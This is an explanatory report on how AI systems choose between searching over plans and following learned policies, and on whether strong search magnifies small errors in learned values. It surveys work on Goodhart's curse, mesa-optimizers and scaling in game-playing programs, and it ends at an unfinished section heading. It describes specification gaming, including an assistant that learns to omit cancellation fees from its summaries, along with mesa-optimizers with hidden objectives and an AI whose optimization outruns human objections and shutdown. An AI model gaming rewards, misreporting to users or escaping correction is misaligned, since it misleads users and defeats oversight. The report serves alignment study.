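# Search and learned policies in AI systems, and how hard each optimizes a learned objective

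## How an AI system chooses, and the argument that search magnifies errors in its values

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose their actions in two broad ways. Some search, meaning that for each decision they generate several candidate plans, score them and carry out the one with the highest score. A chess program does this when it looks through thousands of move sequences before each move. Others follow a learned policy, a mapping from situations to actions built during training, and act without comparing alternatives. A program that labels photographs as cats or dogs works this way. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, searched through sequences of moves but used learned judgments to choose which ones to explore.

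The difference matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. According to a well-known argument, search is dangerous when the scores are even slightly wrong, because a thorough enough search will find the plans whose scores are most inflated. If so, an AI with almost the right values could still act disastrously. If advanced systems do little searching, or if search does not have this effect, much of this concern goes away.

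### The parts of a system that chooses

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to plan a week in Lisbon for two people on 2,000 euros. The assistant's core is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers choose a measure of performance, and a training procedure sets the values automatically by repeatedly making small changes that improve the measure.

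A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, a forward pass takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, appends it and runs the next forward pass on the longer text, so an itinerary of a few hundred words takes several hundred passes. Before the answer, many assistants also write intermediate text called a chain of thought, such as "The Thursday flight is cheaper, but it lands after midnight, and a taxi would cancel out the saving." Every word becomes input to later passes, which lets the model build on partial results.

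A policy is the rule, however complicated, that maps a situation to an action. The assistant's policy might be to propose a small hotel near the old town and a day trip to Sintra when a couple has a mid-range budget. That proposal can be good even if the assistant never considered another, because thousands of requests during training may have shaped the policy.

Reinforcement learning is one way to train a policy. The system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. For the trip assistant, the reward might be 1 if the user books the trip and 0 if not. The reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, and a system can earn it in ways nobody intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming and compare it to a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's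 homework but learns nothing. Similarly, an assistant rewarded for bookings could learn to leave cancellation fees out of its summaries.

Asking people to grade every draft itinerary would be slow, so developers often collect human judgments on a sample and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given point, such as how well a trip is likely to turn out when the flights are booked, there is no hotel yet and 900 euros are left. A world model predicts the consequences of actions, for instance that a forty-minute connection in Madrid will probably end in a missed flight. The assistant can use a world model to test a plan before anyone pays for anything.

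A reader's comment on *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, an essay that Beren Millidge wrote at the company Conjecture, points out that the same reward model can serve either way of choosing. Developers can train the assistant against the reward model until its first draft tends to score well. Most of the computation then happens during training, and each later answer needs little. Or they can skip this training, have the assistant draft fifty itineraries for every request, and keep the one with the highest score. This second method is a simple form of search, and its extra computation must be repeated for each request.

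A learned evaluator is any trained component that scores states, plans or outputs, such as a value function, a reward model or a language model acting as judge. Its evaluation error on a plan is the gap between the score and the plan's true value. If a reward model gives a hotel 9 out of 10 because of its photographs, but the stay would merit a 5, the error is 4 points upward. People in this debate often use an AI's "values" to mean something like an evaluator, the criterion the system uses to rank its own options, but there is disagreement about whether values are that sort of thing.

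### The argument in four premises

People usually state the worry as something like "small errors in an AI's values become disasters under strong optimization". This combines four claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

1. SEARCH. Advanced AI systems will choose what to do by comparing very many plans.
2. ERROR. The learned evaluator that scores those plans is wrong about some of them.
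3. SELECTION. Stronger search picks plans with larger errors, until the true value of the chosen plan falls.
4. NO CORRECTION. Nothing in the system steers it away from those plans.

The conclusion is that small errors in the values of an advanced AI lead to catastrophe.

In the Lisbon example, if the assistant compares ten itineraries, the winner is probably a decent holiday at a hotel with flattering photographs. If it compares ten million, assembled from every listing on the internet, the candidates will include invented hotels with thousands of fake reviews, and cheap connections that exist only because of a misprint in a timetable. Some of these may well outscore any real trip. Both searches use the same evaluator, but the smaller one rarely runs into the evaluator's mistakes. Under NO CORRECTION, no other part of the assistant, such as a habit of confirming odd bookings with the user,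 stops the purchase.

SELECTION contains a weak claim and a strong one, which are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that the winning plan's score will tend to be higher than its true value, as happens in most noisy comparisons. The strong claim is that the winning plan will actually be worse than the plan a narrower search would have found. But a wider search also finds plans that really are better, so whether the strong claim holds depends on how the errors are distributed.

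### Where the argument comes from

The picture of an AI that maximizes a slightly wrong objective comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His essay *Goodhart's Curse* combines two older observations, the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. Under the optimizer's curse, an agent that estimates the worth of many actions and takes the one with the highest estimate has probably overestimated that action. Something similar happens in an auction where an object is worth $10 to every bidder and each bids an honest but noisy guess. The winner is probably someone who guessed too high, even though no bidder tends to guess high. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. According to Yudkowsky, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of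 code, which made the number of lines an even worse measure of productivity.

Yudkowsky argues that if an AI has acquired an approximation, U, of people's true values, V, and searches for the option with the highest U, it will tend to choose one where U exceeds V. This can happen without any ill will, because options with very high U are unusually likely to be ones where U is wrong. He expects the problem to get worse as AI becomes more powerful, since a more powerful system searches a larger space and finds smaller loopholes.

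Yudkowsky also defends something close to NO CORRECTION. He argues that having the AI treat U as an uncertain estimate, and avoid plans where the uncertainty is large, would protect against ignorance of what the target's definition implies but not against a mistake in the definition. In his example, developers formally define the AI's target by reference to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats a person's spoken objection as evidence about the target and acts cautiously. Later it scans a brain in complete detail, which removes the uncertainty. The formal definition turns out to favour feeding people heroin, and someone shouting "stop!" no longer tells the AI anything it doesn't already know. Yudkowsky allows that "mild optimization", in which a system does not push for the highest score it can reach, might avoid the problem, but he warns that search could also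 exploit a loophole in the definition of "mild".

He also concedes that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the curse applies. If the score and the true value are both normally distributed and positively correlated, for example, picking the highest score is still the best strategy and will probably bring a very good result. Strong search over an imperfect score does no harm in that case, so SELECTION needs a further assumption about the errors.

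Yudkowsky's essay starts from an AI that already searches for high U. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers how such a system might arise without anyone designing it. Training could produce what the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself searches over options using an objective represented inside it. The paper also bears on ERROR, because the objective inside the model need not match the one developers trained it on. In the paper's example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behavior in training would look the same either way. A maze with blue doors and some other red object would show the difference.

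In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger said that when a model searches a large space of options, it selects strongly for whatever criterion it uses, so it matters whether people would like that criterion. He saw the real danger in actions so bad that nobody can recover from them, because shutting the system down or training a replacement would come too late. NO CORRECTION therefore has to cover the people around the system as well as its internal checks. In the 2019 paper, Hubinger and his co-authors were certain that the systems of that year did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, but they left open whether later ones would.

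The argument still has defenders. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a specified objective is only a proxy for what the developer intends, and that under strong optimization, the developer's real utility can start to fall as the proxy rises, and can fall without bound.

### Which premises the critics doubt

Millidge doubts SEARCH. He describes Yudkowsky's vision as "a direct optimizer of unbounded power", using "direct optimization" to mean search at the moment of decision. He thinks the first very capable systems are more likely to be hybrids that run mainly on learned responses, because these need much less computation, though he says he remains highly uncertain about this.

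Katja Grace (2022) raises broader doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, here the risk that AI destroys humanity or takes the future out of human hands). On SEARCH, she observes that no physical system can fully maximize a utility function, because the computation is intractable. Real systems therefore fall on a spectrum, and useful ones may be far from the maximizing end. A very large collection of if-then responses, for example, might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a new way to do it. On ERROR, she accepts that an AI's values will not match anyone's exactly, but notes that people's values also differ, and few would call every such difference a catastrophe. She points out that nobody knows how closely an AI's values must match human values to avoid one.

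Quintin Pope, a researcher who appeared on AXRP in 2023, accepts much of SELECTION when a system really does maximize a learned score. His example is a text sentiment classifier trained on only 200 labelled examples. Searching all possible inputs for the one it rates most positive would probably produce nonsense. But he denies that values work like this. People have internal signals that register how well things are going, and they do not want brain surgery to maximize those signals. Alex Turner, who developed this line of thought with Pope and others, objects that an agent can use evaluations to choose without making a high evaluation its goal. If so, NO CORRECTION fails for such an agent, because its own values would lead it to avoid searching for plans that exploit errors in those values. Pope is also sceptical of mesa-optimizers, so he partly agrees with Millidge about SEARCH.

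The four premises alone do not establish the conclusion. An error in values can do damage on the scale the argument predicts only if the system also has long-range goals and the power to act on them. If an assistant is fooled by an invented hotel, the harm is limited to one holiday. Grace argues that a maximizer has reason to alter the world drastically only if it gives enough weight to the distant future; a player who cares most about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to spend years gathering resources.

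## Search and amortized policies defined

People mean different things by "search", which makes it hard to settle whether advanced AI systems will do it. Many of the terms in this debate come from Millidge's 2022 essay, which separates direct from amortized optimization. Direct optimization is search at the moment of decision, as when a chess program searches a tree of possible continuations. In amortized optimization, a system learns from many earlier problems and their solutions, then applies what it learned to new problems.

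Amortization here means spreading the computation spent on training over all the later answers. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example involving a network that learns to encode images of handwritten digits. Solving a batch of 1,024 optimization problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while a trained network predicted solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds.

### The two formulas

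Let $s$ be the situation, $a$ an action or plan, and $\text{score}(s,a)$ the number an evaluator gives to that plan in that situation. Search computes

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A} \ \text{score}(s, a),$$

where $A$ is the set of candidates and "arg max" means the candidate with the highest score. Real systems usually examine only part of $A$.

Amortization starts from $N$ solved cases, each a situation $s_i$ with its solution $a_i^*$. Training fits the parameters $\theta$ of a function $f_\theta$ once, across all of them:

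$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(s_i),\, a_i^*\big).$$

$L$ measures how far the function's answer is from the solution. Once $\hat\theta$ has been fitted, the system outputs $f_{\hat\theta}(s)$. Both formulas involve optimization, but the second optimizes parameters before the new situation comes up, and it contains no score.

Millidge's formulas were different, and readers found faults in them. The version on his website maximized two measures of error, which would select the worst fit; a later version corrected this. One reader also objected that Millidge had defined direct optimization through a problem in Bayesian statistics, fitting a probability distribution to a data point, although his prose was about choosing actions. That reader proposed formulas close to those above.

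Amortization does not actually require solved cases. Amos describes a second way of training, in which the procedure adjusts the parameters so that the function's answers score well on average:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{score}\big(s_i,\, f_\theta(s_i)\big).$$

A function can learn from solved cases or be trained directly on the score its answers receive. Training an assistant against a reward model is closer to the second method. A function that learns from solved cases gets the same penalty for any two answers equally far from the solution, even if one is much worse in practice. For example, it is penalized equally for a plan that reaches the airport an hour later than the ideal plan and one that reaches it an hour earlier, though only the later arrival means a missed flight. Training on the score avoids this problem, but it can get stuck on answers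 that no small change improves.

Amos also makes a distinction that helps classify borderline systems. A "fully amortized" model never uses the objective after training, while a "semi-amortized" model does, for example by producing a first answer and then using the objective to improve it over several steps. The distinction doesn't depend on the amount of computation, so an enormous network may do a great deal of computation for each answer and still be fully amortized.

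### Optimizers, selection and control

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition depends on the system's internal process, so producing good results is not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm. A person found its design by searching through possible ones. Ordinary image classifiers are generally not optimizers either, although training optimized them to make few errors.

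The training procedure is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of the network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and the measure it improves the base objective. If training finds a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is a proposed opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to rank its options is the mesa-objective. Developers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whichever one training happened to find that led to good performance. A hand-written search makes a system an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, as with TreeQN, a network whose designers built a tree search into its computation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar algorithm through training.

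Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in reply to this definition, which he thought left out an important kind of optimization. In selection, a process can try any option, get feedback on how good it is, and try again, and only the final choice counts. Fitting a neural network by repeated adjustment is an example. In control, a system gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer well the first time, and each turn changes which turns remain possible. Thermostats are simple controllers. Demski also counts plants as controllers, something like very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals with no visible representation of a target.

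A chess program does both selection and control. It is a controller during the match because every move counts and it cannot take one back, but it chooses each move by selection among imagined continuations. Demski notes that the program's search can do only as well as its model of the world allows, while whether a move is good depends on its true consequences. ERROR, the second premise of the argument, concerns this gap between modeled and true consequences.

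The three schemes classify the same systems differently. Millidge would call a Lisbon assistant that proposes its usual hotel without considering another an amortized optimizer, but Hubinger and his co-authors would not call it an optimizer. Demski might call it a powerful controller if it also booked the hotel, checked replies and corrected course. A thermostat doesn't fit Millidge's scheme because, although it compares the temperature with a target, it learned nothing and does not search over alternative actions.

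The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but also about whether search is what distinguishes dangerous systems. Demski thinks a trained system could push strongly towards a bad outcome without any internal search, and that the result might be severe misalignment, though not an explicitly planned betrayal. Hubinger and colleagues focus on search because they assume it gives a system coherent objectives. They call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

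Nobody has made any of these boundaries sharp. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. Demski tries several criteria for his own distinction and finds exceptions to each. One criterion is whether earlier choices affect the value of later ones. Pulling a slot machine's lever does not change the machine, but Demski still counts playing a row of them as control because every pull costs money. He eventually suspects that the terms may describe two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. A more recent essay, *Optimisation*, distinguishes behaviour based on predictions about how to reach an outcome from behaviour that some process selected because it reached the outcome. An evolved plant would probably count as "selective" under that distinction, but Demski calls it a controller, so it is not safe to assume that different writers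 use the terms in the same way.

### What unlimited computation would do

Millidge argues that, with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the plan with the highest score, while an amortized optimizer would become the best possible model of its training data. His example is a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to solve AI alignment. The training text contains only present-day people's guesses about what such a book might say, so a perfect model of that text would produce another guess. He infers that amortized systems should mostly stay close to the behaviour in their data, while a direct optimizer can depart from its past behaviour as far as its computation allows. If he is right, a more capable amortized system could even be safer, provided its data contained little unsafe behaviour.

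One reader objected that computation can also produce new data. In reinforcement learning, developers with more computing power would mostly use it to give the agent more experience. Unless something prevented it, an agent with unlimited experience would try extreme plans that score well but that nobody wants, and its policy would learn to produce them.

The objection seems right. Suppose $f_\theta$ can represent any mapping, and training on the score finds the parameters with the highest average score over every situation. The resulting mapping outputs the top-scoring plan in each situation, as an unlimited search would. Millidge's contrast therefore depends on a fixed set of solutions. It suits a language model that learns to predict existing text much better than it suits an agent that learns by trial and error.

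Real policies fall well short of this limit, and in situations unlike those in training they may do something unrelated to the score, whereas a search would still look for the highest-scoring option. But a policy can also learn an evaluator's mistakes during training, so removing search at run time does not by itself remove the problem that SELECTION describes.

### Search that trains a policy, and a policy that guides search

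The strongest game-playing programs of the late 2010s combined search and amortized policies in a loop. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) call their version expert iteration, where the "expert" is a slow tree search and the "apprentice" is a fast neural network. They tested it on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board of hexagons.

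Their search method was Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the worth of a move by playing out many simulated games. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}.$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through position $s$, $n(s,a)$ is the number of those that then tried move $a$, and $r(s,a)$ is the total reward from the simulations that tried it. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second favours moves the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of this second term. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, it plays random moves to the end of the game and credits the result to every move along the path. After 10,000 simulations, the program plays the move it explored most.

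Expert iteration wraps a training loop around this search:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records which moves it prefers.
3. Training fits a new apprentice to imitate those preferences.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches towards promising moves, and the cycle repeats.

The third step is amortization in Millidge's sense, with the search providing the solved cases. Anthony and colleagues compared a network that learned only which move the search chose with one that learned what share of the simulations each move received. The two networks mispredicted the chosen move about equally often, in 47.0 and 47.7 percent of positions. But the network that learned the shares was about 50 points stronger on Elo, the rating scale used in chess, apparently because more of its mistakes were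 in positions where two moves were nearly equally good.

With more data, this network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, so it roughly matched 10,000 simulations per move without running any. The network also improved the search when used to guide it, and the combination won 97 percent of games against the plain search. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56 percent.

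*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes expert iteration as approximate policy iteration, a family of methods that improve a policy in repeated rounds. A simple version looks one step ahead to improve the policy, while a tree search looks several steps ahead. The paper also places AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, in this family.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero's loop. A single network takes a position and gives two outputs: $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for each move, and $v$, an estimate of how the game will end. In training, each search runs 800 simulations, steering towards moves with a high probability, a high average $v$ and few visits so far. The search returns $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, a new set of move probabilities based on how often it visited each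 move. The program draws its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and plays on until the game produces a result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the estimate $v$ towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. The updated network guides the next games. In chess, training started from random play and the rules, and ran for 44 million games over nine hours.

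In the report's terms, $v$ is a learned evaluator, $\mathbf{p}$ is an amortized policy, and the tree is the search. Each round transfers some of the search's results to the network, so the next search starts from better guesses. A stronger system may therefore examine fewer options. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program with a handcrafted evaluator, though it examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million.

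AlphaZero also departs from the formula for search given earlier. It averages the network's estimates over many continuations and, in a match, plays the move it visited most rather than the one that leads to the single highest score. Silver and colleagues suggest that the network's errors tend to cancel in these averages, whereas the usual chess search passes the largest errors up to the final decision. How much a search favours overrated plans may thus depend on how it combines scores as well as on how many it looks at.

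### Hard cases

Some game-playing agents learn a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. This fits the formula for search exactly, but Millidge lists Q-learning as amortized because the agent never works out an action's consequences. Training has already built those consequences into the Q-values. It seems best to call this an amortized evaluation with a very small search on top. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power by how many times a process halves the space of options, and choosing one of four joystick directions halves it only twice. Finding the highest Q-value is a hard search for a robot that can apply any amount of force at each joint. Amos explains that many methods train a second network to predict the best action directly, which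 amortizes the maximization too.

A language model that always writes its most probable next word also takes a maximum over a large vocabulary, but counting that as search would make the term nearly useless. The probabilities are the policy, and no part of the system estimates how well each continuation would turn out.

In best-of-n, an assistant drafts, for example, fifty itineraries and a reward model picks one. This is search, even though every candidate comes from an amortized policy. Whether it meets the definition in Hubinger and colleagues depends on what counts as the system. The language model alone may not search, but it does when combined with the reward model and a few lines of code. For the SEARCH premise, it is more useful to treat the combination as the system, since the combination determines which itinerary the user gets.

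A policy trained on the results of search, like the Hex network playing alone, is amortized by Millidge's definition, but it could still have learned to search internally. Hubinger and colleagues think that an ordinary Q-learning network, if anyone could train one to play chess well, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Its game results would not show whether it searches, because a good set of heuristics could win the same games. Finding out would require examining the network's internal computation.

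Finally, the Lisbon assistant might write a short program that checks every available combination of flights, hotels and day trips and prints the one with the best total. The assistant may have written the program from habit, without considering alternatives, but the system as a whole has searched through perhaps millions of plans. The scorer is a formula in the program, not a learned evaluator, so its errors come from what the assistant forgot to include, such as the cost of a taxi after midnight. Millidge doubts that present networks can easily run a powerful search internally, partly because a forward pass has a fixed length, but that limit does not apply to a program the network writes and runs.

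## Reasons to expect advanced systems to search, and reasons to expect learned heuristics

The SEARCH premise could come true in two ways. Engineers can build search into a system, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, and they will do so wherever it improves results enough to be worthwhile. Training can also produce a network that searches even though nobody designed it to. Whether that happens depends on what kinds of algorithms training tends to find, and the arguments about this have been mostly theoretical.

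### When training might produce a search

Doing well at a task means ruling out most of the possible policies. Training can do this work in advance, by tuning heuristics, or the trained network can do it at run time, by searching whenever it meets a new case. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the better option depends on how varied the cases are. Their model of the choice is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

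$P$ is the total optimization that training supplies, in bits, where one bit halves the set of options. $N$ is the number of situations that each need their own policy. The network does $x$ bits of search in each situation, and $f(x)$ is the optimization training must use to build a network that can search that well. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into heuristics and must be spread across all $N$ situations, while the network can apply all $x$ bits of search to the situation it is in.

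Suppose, for illustration, that $P$ is 1,000 bits and $f(x)$ is $x^2$. With two situations, the best $x$ is 1, and heuristics supply nearly all of the roughly 500 bits each situation gets. With 40 situations, the best $x$ is 20, and each situation gets 35 bits, compared with 25 from heuristics alone. With 100 situations, the whole budget should go into building the search.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. Nearly every chess game reaches positions nobody has seen before, but "don't leave the queen undefended" is good advice in most of them, so the $N$ that matters is much smaller than the number of positions. The same may be true of planning trips, since a new city still has late flights and hotels far from the centre.

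Their other main argument is that search can compress a complicated policy into a short description, and training tends to favour simple functions. A list of every turn through one long maze takes more space than a procedure that can solve any maze. Training might therefore find the general procedure even if it used only one maze.

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, replies that a short program can still need a lot of computation. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is already fixed. Vendrov roughly estimates that size at 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Within that limit,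 search uses computation that could have run a better policy.

Hubinger and colleagues partly agree. They expect a penalty on running time to discourage learned search, and they speculate that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. They also point out that half a search algorithm may be useless, which makes a whole one hard to reach by small improvements. But search is easier to learn when a network can store intermediate results, because it then has more time to compute. Learning to predict people may also encourage search, since a network that can model someone else's planning might reuse the same machinery for its own. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an online version of this part of their paper, adds that learning to search helps a network less when engineers have already supplied a search algorithm.

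As an exception, Vendrov thinks training could well produce a search in randomly generated mazes, because they offer few shortcuts to learn. He also thinks evolution was under more pressure to compress than gradient descent is, because a genome describes a brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets every parameter directly. The remaining disagreement is about what "simple" means for a trained network. One side argues that policies with short descriptions occupy more of the space of possible parameter settings, so training is more likely to find them. Vendrov thinks gradient descent instead favours a small mathematical norm, which need not go with a short description. Neither side has shown which kind of simplicity determines what large networks learn.

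### Planning without comparing many plans

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks much of this scepticism assumes a crude kind of search, which generates complete plans at random and throws out the bad ones. By search he means any process that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. Someone planning the Lisbon trip might start by ignoring every constraint except the calendar. If only two weeks are free, that rules out most possible trips, and they can then look at flights, followed by hotels. Wentworth calls temporarily ignoring the other constraints "relaxing the problem", and argues that it produces useful heuristics in almost any domain.

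He has two further reasons to expect training to find such a process. The first is that search is recursive. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same method for the leg from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so one procedure that accepts any goal gets used many times. The second is that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. If holiday time is scarce, checking the calendar is a good first step in planning either a beach week or a family visit. A compact planner with a stock of such heuristics could serve many goals.

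Vendrov objects that this definition includes methods he would never call search. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard way to solve a set of linear equations, calculates the answer without trying any candidates. He estimates that people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities when they solve a problem, and he calls that "not very search-like". Wentworth answers that the worry about mesa-optimizers was about general problem solving in the first place. *Searching for Search*, an essay from later in 2022, argues that researchers don't really know what "search" covers and have very little idea which algorithms networks learn.

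The number of plans a system compares matters less to the argument about value errors than the SEARCH premise suggests. A system can reach an extreme score by comparing very many plans, but it can also do so with a constraint that eliminates a million plans in one step, and an exact solver finds the top-scoring plan without comparing any. If that plan's score is wrong, the efficient method selects it just as an exhaustive search would. Wentworth's planner is less worrying if it stops at the first plan that solves the problem, because it then doesn't need to find a plan with an extreme score.

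Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it resembled the brain, describes planning with even fewer candidates. In his picture, a learned system produces thoughts, including possible plans, and a learned value function estimates how good each one is. A thought that rates well persists and can lead to action; otherwise another thought replaces it. Innate circuits supply the rewards that train the value function. This is search with a learned evaluator, though it usually considers one option at a time.

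Experiments suggest that people sometimes plan and sometimes act on habit, which psychologists call model-based and model-free control. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues had volunteers choose between two options. Each option usually led to its own pair of gambles, but occasionally led to the other option's pair. If a person won after one of these unusual transitions, habit would tend to make them repeat their first choice, because a reward had followed it. Someone planning ahead would switch, because the other option was more likely to lead back to the winning gamble. The volunteers' choices showed a mixture of both. Millidge interprets the wider literature similarly: people rely on learned responses when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

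One reader told Vendrov that search seems central to human abilities, and challenged him to describe an equally capable algorithm that doesn't search. Vendrov credits those abilities to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge across generations. His example from AI is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, a complicated strategy video game. He thinks AlphaStar very probably doesn't evaluate many options before it acts.

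### What search costs in open-ended settings

A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 729 million sequences of six moves. A travel assistant can send any message to any hotel at every step, so the number of possibilities has no obvious limit. It also lacks some relevant information, such as whether the hotel is overbooked, so it has to plan for several possible states of the world at once, which takes much more computation than planning from a known position.

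Errors in the world model accumulate too. If the model predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, a twenty-step plan unfolds as predicted only 36 percent of the time. A policy trained on how past bookings turned out can act without making the intermediate predictions. A planner can reduce the accumulated error by carrying out one step, looking at the result and planning again, but it then has to run a new search each time.

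Millidge forecasts hybrids that run mainly on learned responses, partly because of these difficulties. He acknowledged in 2022 that methods that plan with a learned model were catching up with those that don't. He is also doubtful about search inside a forward pass, because a pass has a fixed length and cannot loop back, while tree search needs many repeated steps and branches. He grants that larger networks or new designs might change that.

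The limit applies to a single forward pass. A language model's written text carries partial results from each pass to the next, and Hubinger and colleagues expect this kind of memory to favour search. Developers can also add search from outside the model, and they now spend heavily on computation at answer time. Millidge's structural point is therefore good evidence about what a single forward pass can do, but much weaker evidence about whole systems.

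### The exchange rate in board games

In board games, researchers can measure how much search adds to a program's strength by switching it off. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports this comparison for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from games against itself. With five seconds of search per move, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, when it played the move its network rated most probable, its rating was 3,055. A 200-point gap on this scale means that the stronger player wins about 75 percent of games, so with a gap of 2,130 points the network alone would almost never beat the version that searches.

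Even without search, the network nearly equalled AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion two years earlier, in 2015. AlphaGo Fan was rated 3,144 with its search running on 176 graphics processors.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas. Both programs played with a search of 400 simulations per move and also without search. Without search, they chose moves using either the network's move probabilities or its estimates of the position after each legal move.

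| Program | Move probabilities only | Position estimates only | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not reported | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The Go and chess ratings come from different pools of players, so only differences within a row mean much. In chess, search added between 440 and 693 points. The larger gain in Go could come from the game itself, or from a search that probably ran for thousands of simulations per move. Leela's position estimates, with no further search, came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network made up for most of the points lost by not searching further.

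Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, worked out how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved them at many points in training, and measured their strength against a program that plays perfectly on boards of those sizes. On the 9×9 board he also varied the size of the search, from a single position up to 512. At constant strength, ten times as much training allowed about fifteen times less search:

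$$\Delta \log_{10}(\text{search per move}) \approx -1.2 \times \Delta \log_{10}(\text{training}).$$

This surprised Jones, who had expected to need much less computation at run time than in training. His explanation is that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to improve play across every possible position.

Whether extra training or extra search uses less computation also depends on how many moves the program plays, because training happens once and search happens at every move. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses one of Jones's curves, gives a figure of about 4.1 million arithmetic operations for searching one position. Suppose training took $10^{15}$ operations, a figure chosen for illustration. Ten times as much training would take an extra $9 \times 10^{15}$ operations and would let the program search 32 positions per move instead of 480,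 saving about 1.8 billion operations per move. After roughly five million moves, the savings would exceed the extra training. On this reasoning, an assistant that answers millions of similar requests should rely mostly on training. Search makes more sense for rare and valuable problems, such as designing a drug, where there are too few similar cases to justify the extra training.

Jones measured how far search during training can replace search during play. All of his networks learned from games played with a 64-position search, so the result does not show that networks can be trained without any search.

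Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, later found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, and estimated the best network size for a given amount of training. They leave open whether their law carries over to Go and chess. If it does, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have been stronger for the same training with networks up to a hundred times larger. The measured gap between network and search may therefore make a network alone look weaker than it could be. But a small network takes less compute to run, so a program with a time limit can search more positions with it.

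All of these games favor search because the program has the exact rules, so it can simulate moves without error, and the final result is beyond dispute. A travel assistant has neither advantage, so the trade-off between search and learned heuristics could be quite different for its work.

### A network that learned from a search engine

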